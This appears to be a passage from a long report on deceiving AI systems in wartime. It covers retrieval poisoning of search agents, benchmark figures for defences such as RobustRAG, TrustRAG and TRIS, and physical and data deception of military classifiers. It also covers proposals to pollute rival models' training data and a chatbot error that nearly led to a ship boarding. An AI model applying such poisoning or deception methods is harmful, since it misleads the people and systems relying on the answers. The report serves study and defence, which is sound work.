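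People using the same search tool got 98% right with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. The comparison probably overstates how well people resist it, because participants saw each question under both conditions and some had already found the true answer before they saw the false article. It also covered only 50 questions from one of the four invented worlds, and Shah and Ozgur present it only as a check that the questions were answerable. Even so, the gap between 93% and 18% is far too large for remembered answers to explain.

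### Results on newer models

All six of those models now have successors. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested more recent models on 100 research tasks, such as working out which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered every shipment on time. Each task had two separate sets of records, and combining the records in either set gave the correct answer. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer.

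| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

Newer models were still vulnerable in mid-2026, and the false document could mislead them without a guaranteed place at the top of the results. The test is harder than most news questions, though, because the false answer was written out in one sentence and the model had to piece together the true one. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's score with the false document present rose from 12% in a single run to 63%. News reports usually state their main fact directly, so 63% is probably the better estimate of how the model would score on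 questions about a war.

GPT-5.4 could also do the reasoning. Given all the records at once, it got 91% right despite the false document. When it had to search for them, the false document seems to have made it stop early, as its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5.

Other tests of search agents, which are models that run many searches on their own, support the same conclusion. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), agents adopted a false conclusion in an average of 54.7% of their reports with one misleading document, and in none without it.

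A planted document can mislead a model even if it is true. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) added true documents that answered a slightly different question, and accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The drop varied widely between models. Tongyi DeepResearch fell from 69.3% to 52.0% on one set of questions, while Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points. In a sample of 100 runs per model, Tongyi opened at least one added document in 74 runs and Gemini in two. In a war, an attacker could do the same after a strike on a city by recirculating accurate reports of last year's strike there.

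Bi and colleagues tested how agents respond to false claims that appear to be supported. They gave ten agents shopping questions and planted pages about invented brands, first as bare assertions, then inside ordinary-looking guides, and finally with certificates, ratings and customer feedback, keeping the number of planted pages the same. As the apparent support grew, the agents became worse at recognising that the evidence was doubtful. They checked more when told to be careful, but those that had already accepted an invented brand rarely rejected it afterwards.

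In this shopping test, agents that could search recommended the false brands less often than models that received all the pages at once. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern with the supplier records, probably because those records contained proof that the false answer was wrong. Nothing on a page about an invented brand disproves it, so an agent has to search elsewhere and find nothing about the brand. A false report of a strike on a remote village is more like the invented brand.

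### How the defences work

Most defences sit between the search and the model and decide which documents to pass on.

RobustRAG, from 2024, has the model answer from each document separately and combines the answers, so that one persuasive document can't influence how the model reads the rest. Its guarantee holds only if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are planted. In the bridge example, where at least three of the five documents are planted, the attacker's answer would win every time.

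**Clustering.** Texts planted for the same question tend to resemble one another, so their embeddings lie close together. TrustRAG (2025) removes groups of suspiciously similar documents. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) sorts the documents into three groups with a second embedding model and keeps only the largest.

**Looking for the question.** TRIS also deletes documents whose opening words nearly repeat the question.

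TrustRAG can remove documents that conflict with what the model already knows. In the corresponding step, TRIS has the model answer without any documents and then compare each document with that answer. TRIS removes a document only if it strongly contradicts the answer and shows no sign of being a legitimate update, and keeps any document the model can't judge.

Bin Munir and colleagues compared the three systems under the PoisonedRAG attack, using five planted texts per question and GPT-3.5, a very old model, to write the answers. Each cell gives the share of answers that repeated the planted claim, then the share that were correct.

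| Set of questions | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG | TRIS | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% / 33% | 2% / 63% | 2% / 74% | 3% / 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 87% / 13% | 1% / 5% | 11% / 57% | 14% / 58% | 74% |
| MS MARCO | 64% / 32% | 5% / 76% | 20% / 60% | 4% / 76% | 82% |

RobustRAG stopped nearly every attack on HotpotQA but answered only 5% of the questions correctly, too few to be useful. Its accuracy depends heavily on the settings. In a smaller test with a better threshold, it answered 66.7% of questions correctly and repeated the planted claim only 3.3% of the time. However, it needed 31 to 36 model calls per question, while TRIS in its usual form needs one and takes about a third of a second.

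Most of the gain from TRIS on Natural Questions came from checking whether documents repeated the question, which by itself cut the rate of planted answers from 67% to 4%. CamoDocs avoids this repetition, but neither study tested TRIS against it. When Bin Munir and colleagues reworded the planted texts so that they no longer repeated the question, the clustering and question filters let through 32% of the attacks. Adding the memory check cut this to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question, a delay that someone deciding whether to go to a shelter would notice but an analyst writing a morning briefing would not.

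The number of documents matters even more. These tests retrieved 50 per question, so the five planted ones were a small minority. When only five documents were retrieved, TRIS failed almost completely, and 85 to 93% of answers repeated the planted claim. With 50 documents and no defence, a single planted text had no measurable effect. Retrieving more documents is an easy precaution on a subject with plenty of coverage. But on a new event, the other 40 or so documents will be about something else, and if most of them cover last year's attack, the largest group may consist of old news.

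**Source reputation.** A filter can also give more weight to publishers with a good record. Models do this only weakly without such a filter. In *DRNOISE*, among cases GPT-5.4 had previously got right, it switched to the false answer 84% of the time when the claim appeared in a trade publication, 83% when it appeared in an official audit report and 54% when it appeared in an anonymous forum post. The forum post was also more tentative, which may explain some of the difference. A list of trusted publishers would be stricter, but it would exclude a resident with no posting history, who may be the only witness in the first half hour, and it would still admit a false story repeated by a well-known newspaper.

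**Provenance tracking** records where each document came from and tries to trace its claim to the first publication. A simple version removes copied articles, which worked well in the tests of circular reporting. Lu and colleagues mention systems that trace a bad answer back to the documents that caused it. This protects later users, but not the person who already received the wrong answer.

Instructions to the model also help somewhat. Telling GPT-5.4 to verify what it found raised its score with the false document from 12% to 28%. Telling it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised the score to between 64% and 67%, but whoever wrote that instruction knew what the attack looked like. In a war, the underlying records might be satellite images or hospital lists, and few of those are public on the first day.

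### The first true report

A filter that removes unsupported claims will also remove the first accurate report of an event, because nobody has confirmed it yet. Ordinary questions make it hard to measure how often this happens. If the filter deletes a true document about a film from 1995, the model may still answer correctly from its training data, so the loss won't appear in the test results.

*NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection that avoids this problem. GPT-4o wrote 15 fictional news stories, each a sequence of ten events, and 1,800 articles about them. The people and organisations are invented. For each new event, the program drafted several incompatible continuations and picked one at random, to keep the plot from drifting towards real events. A model reading these articles has little prior knowledge of what they describe, much as it would on the first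 day of a war.

Jung and colleagues ran TrustRAG on this collection without planting any documents in it. TrustRAG removed 91% of the articles, although all of them were genuine within the fictional world.

| Llama 3.1 8B, no attack | NeoQA (invented news) | HotpotQA (older facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without documents | 3.3% | 37.2% |
| Correct with all retrieved documents | 29.1% | 49.1% |
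| Correct after TrustRAG's filter | 5.8% | 43.7% |
| Documents removed | 91% | 13% |

On the invented news, retrieval added 26 percentage points and the filter removed 23 of them, about 90% of the benefit. On HotpotQA, the filter removed only 5.4 points, which was 45% of what retrieval had added. A developer who tested the filter only on older facts could easily conclude that it was nearly harmless.

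The filter gave little protection on the invented news either. When the researchers added CamoDocs documents, the model gave the planted answer 23% of the time and the correct one only 9%.

TrustRAG may have deleted so much for two reasons. First, NeoQA has 12 articles about each event, so genuine articles resemble one another as planted ones do. Articles about a real air strike also resemble one another, especially when many outlets use the same agency report. Second, the model had no knowledge of the events with which to corroborate the articles. Jung and colleagues varied the threshold for suspicious similarity from 0.10 to 0.99, and accuracy never rose above 12.6%, so the similarity step is probably not the only cause.

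Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model that got only 29% right even when given every article, and a stronger model might lose less accuracy. But its training data would still not include an event that happened this morning.

TRIS gave a more encouraging result in a much smaller test. Bin Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about real events from after GPT-3.5's cutoff. The memory check made no judgement on any of them, so it kept all 50 genuine documents, and the other two filters removed all 30 planted ones. Keeping documents the model can't judge is clearly better than deleting them, but it means the memory check gives no protection on new events. Only the other two filters can then catch planted documents, and a reworded document can often get past them.

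Ten questions are also too few to settle the matter, and they were about events the model knew nothing of. Maduro's capture was a harder case, because the first true report contradicted what models had learned. TRIS makes an exception for documents that show signs of a legitimate update, which might have let that report through, but ToxicRAG's documents imitate such updates. Nobody has tested TRIS against ToxicRAG, but a check that relies on the text and the model's memory seems unlikely to reliably tell real updates from fake ones.

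A better approach for breaking news may be to keep unconfirmed reports but restrict how the model can use them. The answer could state that one local outlet reports a strike on the bridge and that no other source has confirmed it. That way the user learns of a real strike early, and if the report is planted, they at least know that only one outlet supports it.

This requires a model to recognise when its evidence is incomplete, and the models that Glockner and colleagues tested were bad at it. With all the articles available, the best overall, Qwen2.5 32B, answered 79% of the questions that required combining two facts. When the researchers removed articles containing a necessary fact, it recognised only 42% of the time that it could no longer answer. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better. It would be worth running the same test on a current model, with planted articles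 mixed in, before a developer relies on its labels like "unconfirmed".

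## Deceiving military AI that reads sensors and reports

Planted web pages deceive a model through text, but military software also processes satellite photographs, radar echoes, heat images and intercepted radio traffic. An enemy can falsify these too, sometimes with just a wooden gun in a field. Armies have always deceived one another, and most of the theory of military deception still applies when a program examines the evidence before any officer does.

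### How deception works

The strategists Bell and Whaley define deception as the distortion of perceived reality. They recognise only two ways to do it, hiding the true and showing the false, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*. For example, an army can hide a missile launcher under a camouflage net and put an inflatable one in the next field. Most plans use both methods, because an enemy who has found the inflatable launcher may stop looking for the real one.

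Some deceptions increase ambiguity, so that the enemy doesn't know what to believe. A US Army manual quoted by FAS lists delayed decisions, paralysis and forces sent to the wrong places among the hoped-for effects. Other deceptions reduce ambiguity by making the enemy confident in one wrong answer. A 1981 CIA research project recommended this second approach where possible, in maxims reprinted in *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025). Allied planners used it in 1944, when they convinced the Germans that the invasion of France would come at the Pas-de-Calais.

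Software can detect the first effect in itself more easily than the second. Suppose a program has to predict which of three bridges an armoured column will cross, and gives bridge $i$ the probability $p_i$. Its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

If a deception leaves all three bridges equally likely, $H$ is 1.58 bits, the highest possible value, and the program can warn its user that the answer is uncertain. If the deception makes one wrong bridge 90% likely and the other two 5% each, $H$ falls to 0.57 bits, and the program gives no warning even though it now assigns the right bridge a 5% chance. The search agents that Shah and Ozgur tested failed in this second way, stating high confidence in a planted answer.

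Liu and colleagues built software that deceives by ambiguity. It chooses each step of a route to keep an observer uncertain about its destination while still making progress towards it. In tests, 69 people and a simple intention-recognition program tried to work out where the software was going. It hid its destination from both better than an honest agent did, though the destination became clearer as the route went on.

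### When software examines the evidence first

American doctrine has usually treated enemy sensors as a channel for deceiving the enemy commander. Ryan and Singer expect that future deceivers will also target the algorithms that advise commanders.

Software makes mistakes that people wouldn't. A person will still recognise an aircraft with tyres on its wings, but an image classifier may not.

Copies of the same program also tend to make the same mistake. If ten analysts each have an independent 30% chance of falling for a decoy, the chance that all ten fall for it is about 1 in 170,000. But ten drones running the same classifier will probably all accept the decoy or all reject it. An army that captures one drone can test disguises on it before using them.

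The most serious change may be that software decides what people see. Suppose a program scans 100,000 images a day and passes 500 to analysts. An analyst may spot a decoy among the 500, but nobody will see a real launcher that the program missed in the other 99,500. Human review therefore protects better against false targets than against hidden ones.

### Tyres and stripes

In autumn 2023, satellite images showed tyres covering Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2 air base, which Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked. Some observers thought the tyres were meant as crude armour. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation at a public discussion. If a model is being used to find planes from above and someone puts tyres on the wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

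The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents this as confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles, some of which compare camera images with stored pictures of the target. That purpose is plausible, but in the quoted remarks Moore describes computer vision in general, gives no failure rate, and does not indicate whether any Ukrainian weapon ever missed a bomber because of tyres.

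Moore's larger point was that if retraining a model takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Suppose Russia changed the covering every 30 days. A unit that could label new pictures and retrain its model in three days would have an outdated model 10% of the time, while a unit that needed six months would never catch up.

In June 2026 RFE/RL reported that Russia was painting military vehicles in bold "dazzle" patterns as Ukrainian drones attacked supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explained that a classifier learns from many example images to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. A truck painted in dazzle patterns may differ too much from those examples for the software to recognise it.

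Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) quotes a Russian military channel as saying the stripes are unlikely to affect current drone algorithms. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* points out that paint also does little against a thermal camera and can make a truck easier for a person to see. That visibility is a serious problem if a person approves every strike, as a spokesman for Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology programme, says happens. The use of tyres and stripes is well documented, but nobody has published evidence that either saved a vehicle.

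### Decoys

Decoys have worked much better, at least against people. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* reports that the Ukrainian steel company Metinvest had supplied 250 replica guns and radars by August 2023. Ukraine's air force commander later said that Russian missiles had hit mock Patriot launchers and aircraft. In January 2026 a Russian drone unit destroyed what looked like an F-16. Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026) reports that the drone's footage showed a misshapen air intake and drooping wings, and that the unit admitted it had hit a fake.

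A decoy can also provoke the enemy into revealing information. War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, by a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk, describes a fake radio call made in January 2025. The Ukrainians didn't know who held a trench, so the veteran pretended to be in it and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, apparently with a prisoner. Their response showed that the Russians held the trench and had been listening to the radio.

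Air decoys are partly meant to make the defender spend money. Russia sends unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones among its armed ones and fits the decoys with a lens that makes them look similar on radar. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each and reportedly made up half of some swarms. A $500,000 Western interceptor missile costs at least 50 times as much as the decoy it destroys. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, which removes most of Russia's cost advantage and may reverse it.

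Ground decoys are harder to justify on cost. An inflatable vehicle costs at least $10,000 and a basic attack drone about $400, so the decoy would have to draw at least 25 drones to cost the attacker as much as it cost the defender. It can still be worth buying if it saves one real vehicle.

The veteran now runs a company that makes decoys, and so has a reason to exaggerate, but calls the main claim, that decoys affect automated classifiers, "my proposal, not an observed result". In November 2026 Russian forces were putting uniformed mannequins and dummy machine guns beside roads in occupied Ukraine, probably to mislead drones with machine vision. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reports that there is no reliable data on whether the decoys work.

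### False positions, images and documents

Some deceptions use false data rather than physical objects. Ships, like aircraft, broadcast their identity and position by radio. Tracking websites collect the ships' broadcasts but cannot verify them all. In June 2021 such sites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed it moored in Odesa. Software that relied on tracking data alone would have reported a provocation that never took place, though there is no sign that whoever faked the track meant to deceive AI.

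Deception with synthetic satellite images is more hypothetical. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence procurement agency, mentions it as a possible military use. An army that receives pictures directly from its own satellites would be hard to deceive this way, because the forger would have to break into the system. A forger could much more easily reach analysts who collect images from social media.

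Meier also suggests that if someone posts a genuine photo revealing an army's air-defence battery, the army could bury the photo under thousands of generated fakes. Meier wrote in March 2025 that convincing images of anything more complicated than a portrait were still hard to generate, but image generators have improved a lot since then.

In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, describe a computer-generated picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. They ask whether an army could arrange decoys, radio signals and real equipment so that the enemy's sensors record something equally meaningless. An army could also add signs of forgery to its own genuine radio traffic, so that a program trained to find fakes would reject it. Nobody is known to have done either in a war.

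The demonstrations are stronger for text. Researchers have repeatedly used retrieval poisoning to make models give false answers in experiments, but no one has reported its use against a military system.

### Chinese and American plans

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), write openly about "counter-AI warfare". Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, published in November 2025, describes a night exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in which one side's artillery appeared to wipe out the other's. Many of the targets were decoy guns and imitation unit signatures that misled the attackers' sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Firing gave away the attackers' positions, and they lost more than half of their fire units. The exercise can't show how much the AI contributed to the mistake, because human gunners also fire at decoys.

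An article in the PLA's newspaper in May 2025 divided counter-AI warfare into attacks on three things:

- Data: coatings and emitters give a vehicle the radar, heat or even engine vibration of another type, and false examples corrupt what the enemy's models learn from.
- Algorithms: crafted inputs exploit a model's weak points or send it on fruitless searches.
- Computing power: missiles or cyberattacks destroy data centres and links, or electronic noise overloads them.

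During training in August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment had its pilots sort real targets from fake ones. In April 2025 the PLA's newspaper warned that Chinese commanders could become dependent on technology, and recommended war games in which they practise overruling bad advice from a machine. Chinese companies sell inflatable radar vehicles, camouflage against several kinds of sensor, and software for attacking and testing AI models. Sales pages and newspaper articles are weak evidence of what the PLA could do in a war, but they show that it treats an opponent's AI as something to attack.

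Americans have made similar proposals. In a March 2025 opinion piece for C4ISRNET, Chuck de Caro, a former information-warfare researcher for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, proposes polluting the data that Chinese language models learn from. He compares this to the strips of foil that blinded German radar in the Second World War. He suggests giving weapons names that are already common online, so that a search for a new fighter aircraft returns pages about a celebrity. He would also exploit the biases of China's leaders, such as Xi Jinping's demand for rapid modernisation by 2027, which might push engineers into mistakes.

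This is one commentator's proposal, not US policy, and the idea of giving an aircraft a celebrity's name looks weak. The shared name would defeat a crude keyword search, but adding a word such as "engine" or "cockpit" to the search would separate the aircraft from the celebrity. Polluting the open web would also affect American models, including any on GenAI.mil that draw on Google Search.

Ryan and Singer's report, which US European Command partly funded, is more measured. They expect both sides to deceive the software that advises commanders and to need AI to detect deception. American research agencies have also worked on defending models. DARPA's GARD programme studied how to make them resist manipulated inputs, and IARPA's TrojAI programme looked for hidden triggers planted in them.

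### Whether AI thickens the fog

Geist and Blumenthal argued in 2019 that AI might make it harder for commanders to see what is happening in a war. Around 2000, the American admiral Bill Owens had predicted that US commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". Geist and Blumenthal imagined "fog of war machines", programs that plan deceptions automatically. In their argument, the hiding side has better information because it knows exactly what its own forces look like to a sensor and can model them in detail, while the searching side has only noisy fragments, some of them false. The programs that combine these fragments depend on assumptions and approximations, which a deceiver can exploit.

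The usual reply is that deceiving many sensors is harder than deceiving one. This principle is named after R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer in the Second World War. A painted silhouette looks like a bomber from above, but other sensors can detect that it has no height or warm engines. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 was no longer enough and that a decoy also had to imitate signatures and patterns of activity.

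An example shows how far this goes. Suppose three independent sensors each recognise a real missile launcher 70% of the time and mistake a decoy for one 40% of the time. The results depend on how many of them have to agree before the software reports a launcher:

| Rule | Real launchers reported | Decoys reported |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor used alone | 70% | 40% |
| Any one of three | 97% | 78% |
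| At least two of three | 78% | 35% |
| All three | 34% | 6% |

Requiring two sensors to agree gives better results than a single sensor on both counts, so the reply is partly right. But the strictest rule, which rejects nearly every decoy, also misses two-thirds of the real launchers. An enemy can benefit from a strict rule by hiding its launchers, or from a loose one by building decoys. The figures also depend on the sensors making independent mistakes. The second half of Jones's principle is that a deception becomes more convincing as the deceiver controls more of the channels. A decoy with a heater, a radar reflector and a radio transmitter can mislead all three sensors together, but it costs much more, so in practice adding sensors mostly makes deception more expensive.

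The war in Ukraine doesn't support Owens's prediction. Drones and satellites watch the front constantly, yet Ukraine surprised Russia with its 2024 offensive into the Kursk region, after encouraging the belief that it couldn't attack on that scale. In September 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove, and its commander called deception a key factor. The corps also says its electronic warfare helped disrupt or suppress about 20,000 Russian drones, so part of its success came from blinding the enemy rather than deceiving it.

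These deceptions used radio calls, feints, rubber and wooden decoys and, near Lyptsi in December 2024, loudspeakers playing recorded voices behind Russian lines. None of them required a fog of war machine. The war is good evidence that deception still works under heavy surveillance, but so far it provides little evidence on whether AI favours the deceiver.

### Nine feints in a simulated city

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes a 2005 DARPA test of RAID, a program for predicting an enemy's next moves. A commander fought simulated battles in a city against five experienced war-gamers playing insurgents. The same commander fought each battle twice, once with RAID's predictions and once with those of a four-person expert staff.

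The insurgent players attempted nine feints. RAID identified four and the staff identified three, so both missed more than half. If two equally good observers each had a 39% chance of noticing each feint, their counts would differ by at least one about four times in five, so this result can't show which was better. Ownby and Kott also don't report the number of false alarms, and a program that raised forty to find four feints would be of little use.

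The conditions were generous because both sides knew the location, strength and movement of every unit, as in chess. Neither side could hide anything or set out decoys. The researchers planned to cut the initial information to about 25% in the next phase.

RAID did better at other tasks. It predicted where enemy teams would go with errors about half as large as the staff's, and players said it kept track of every team when people became absorbed in one event. It also won 11 of 18 pairs of battles, though chance alone would produce a result at least that good 24% of the time.

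Ownby and Kott did not tell the insurgent players whether they faced software or people, and the players couldn't work it out. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant that nobody could design a feint to exploit RAID's particular weaknesses, which is the central aim of counter-AI warfare. The experiment is fairly encouraging about how well software handles ordinary deception, but it provides almost no evidence about deception designed to fool the software itself.

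### Ruses, perfidy and algorithms

Most of these methods are legal. Gary Corn, formerly the chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, writes in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) that military deception is a well-established and legitimate method of warfare, with a few narrow exceptions. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses, and doesn't require the target to be human.

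The main exception is perfidy. The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing enemies by inviting them to trust that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that trust. Soldiers who pretend to surrender and then open fire commit perfidy.

It is less clear how this applies to an algorithm. Suppose soldiers paint an armoured vehicle with a pattern that looks like camouflage to people but makes a drone's software classify the vehicle as an ambulance, then use this protection to get close and attack. One could argue that they betrayed the confidence of the drone's owner, who programmed it to respect ambulances, or that they betrayed no one's confidence because no person believed anything false. The first view seems better, because otherwise armies would have a reason to stop programming drones to spare ambulances. Painting a red cross on the vehicle would be easier to judge,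 since a separate rule forbids misuse of the emblem.

Corn is mainly concerned with civilians, and asks who is responsible if a false signal convinces an enemy that a command post is in an apartment block and the enemy bombs it. The question predates AI. On D-Day, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches.

Legal responsibility for an attack may depend on who controls the weapon. Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, an expert guide to the law of armed conflict, someone who takes control of a weapon system becomes responsible for its use, depending on how much control they have and for how long. A hacker who steers an enemy missile into a hospital is therefore responsible for the attack. Someone who only feeds the enemy false information has much weaker control. The manual suggests that they may still be responsible if the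 civilian harm was foreseeable, but Corn warns that equating deception with control could relieve the deceived attacker of the duty to take precautions. An army that knows its software is easy to deceive might have to check its data more carefully before it strikes, though Corn leaves open how much checking the law requires.

### Intelligence tools without an opponent

Intelligence agencies also use AI for open-source intelligence, which means collecting and summarising public material such as news, social media and leaked data. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of such tools and related methods. Researchers had tested the agentic systems, which choose their own tools and searches, only when nobody was trying to deceive them.

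Researchers had rarely measured even ordinary errors. More than twenty of the studies named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that other researchers can't reproduce. The review is not exhaustive, since the researchers chose the studies partly by expert judgement, and armies may have run secret tests. But the lack of measurement is striking, given how easily planted documents mislead general search agents.

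Good scores on easy tests can also be misleading. In one study in the review, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice cybersecurity questions correctly, while human experts averaged 72%. Another study in the review tested models on the work threat analysts do, from sorting raw material to writing a report. No model met a standard that analysts would accept on the harder tasks.

In a useful test, the hostile team would know that it faced software and have a copy to practise on, unlike the RAID players. The team could plant documents, set out decoys and change its methods after each failure, while the testers recorded false alarms, missed targets and the time needed to retrain. Defense One recommends a version of this for American units, with AI-equipped opponents and both real and fake targets in every major exercise. Until such results exist, Palmieri and colleagues would let AI collect and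 sort material but leave verification to analysts.

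## From a chatbot's answer to a military operation

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a mistaken intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear weapons components. The error came from a chatbot that an American analyst had asked for help. Nobody has suggested that an enemy planted it.

### The report on the Chinese ship

Two CNN reporters, Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, made the episode public on 18 September. A Romanian broadcaster's close rendering of their article, Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, gives this sequence:

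1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo.
2. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about it.
3. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
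5. Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the boarding off.

The account rests on four unnamed people, one of whom said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". News outlets in many languages repeated the story within days, but they all got it from CNN, so their reports don't independently confirm it. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a defence official declines to discuss specific intelligence reports and promises "rigorous verification" of intelligence, which neither confirms nor denies the story.

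Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that nobody has published the ship's name, the date, the real cargo or the AI model. The analyst's exact question is also unknown, and its wording could matter a great deal. Asking "Could any of this be for a nuclear weapons programme?" rather than the neutral "What is this cargo?" invites a yes, because many pumps, valves and special steels have both civilian and nuclear uses. CNN's sources call the error a hallucination, but without knowing the cargo, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot invented the components or drew a bad inference from a real item on the manifest.

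It is also unclear how close the military came to boarding the ship, since "preparing to board" could mean ten minutes or several hours away. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that the military nearly attacked the ship, but CNN described a boarding. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds, without giving a source, that the ship continued its voyage.

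The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says the analyst may have used GenAI.mil. That seems unlikely if the chatbot itself looked up secret intercepts, because months later the Pentagon was still planning to put frontier models on its secret networks. But The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed the secret material to the chatbot. In that case almost any chatbot could have produced the answer, and using a commercial one would have been a serious security breach.

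Most of the Chinese reaction on record comes from analysts. In the state-run Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Shen Yi of Fudan University calls for the two countries to agree on ways to stop technological failures from escalating, without sharing military models. China's foreign ministry had commented in April on a different ship, an Iranian freighter that US forces had intercepted and that Donald Trump said might hold a gift from China. According to the transcript in 中評社's *外交部4月24日例行記者會全文* (2026), the ministry's spokesman rejected accusations without a factual basis and objected to disruption of normal trade. China would presumably have responded much more strongly to an armed boarding of a Chinese ship over nonexistent nuclear parts.

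### How a standard format hides an inference

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Most people are somewhat suspicious of a chatbot's answer, but military officials trust standard intelligence reports, according to Știrile ProTV's account.

Suppose a ship's manifest lists industrial valves. There is a 30% chance that they are the type used in nuclear work and, if they are, a 20% chance that they are meant for a weapons programme. The chance that the ship is carrying parts for such a programme is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. A chatbot might write that the valves "are consistent with" nuclear use. When an analyst asks it for a report, the chatbot adds a heading, a date and a classification marking, and shortens the finding to "The vessel is transporting components of a nuclear weapons programme." A commander who reads that sentence can't tell that the chance was only 6%,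 or that a chatbot made both inferences.

Human analysts also drop caveats, but a commander can call them and ask how they know, and they can usually explain the reasoning because they did it themselves. An analyst who only reformatted a chatbot's conclusion would have to do the analysis from scratch to answer. Correct formatting also used to be some evidence of care, because people who knew the format had generally had the training that goes with it, but now anyone can produce it in seconds.

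A precise number can hide doubt in the same way. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion piece that recalls May 2011, when President Barack Obama's advisers studied much the same intelligence but gave different estimates of how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. The writer imagines an AI system merging these estimates into a probability of 63.7%. The figure would look more exact than any adviser's estimate, but the president would no longer see that the advisers disagreed, or why.

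### What US intelligence standards require

American intelligence agencies have had rules against this kind of report for years. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis, and Directive 206 sets them for sourcing. Under the 2015 version of Directive 203, analysts have to:

- describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods
- explain how uncertain their main judgements are
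- distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements
- consider alternative explanations.

The directive also assigns fixed percentage ranges to words of probability. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. Under these rules, the analyst in the valve example would have had to write that the ship was "very unlikely" to be carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine anyone launching aircraft on that basis.

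Directive 206 requires source citations in finished analysis so that a reader can trace a statement to the reporting behind it, and this requirement probably would have exposed the error. Separating evidence from judgement would have shown that "nuclear weapons components" was an inference, which is a reason for suspicion, but not whether the inference was sound. A citation would have led the reader to the manifest and the intercepts, where they could have seen that the conclusion didn't follow. Perfil reports that officials found the mistake by going back to the original data. The report may have contained citations that nobody opened until the aircraft were in the air.

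The directives may not have applied, though. They cover the 18 agencies of the intelligence community, which don't include a special operations command, although military analysts generally train to similar standards. They also cover finished analysis rather than raw reports, and it isn't clear from CNN's description which this was.

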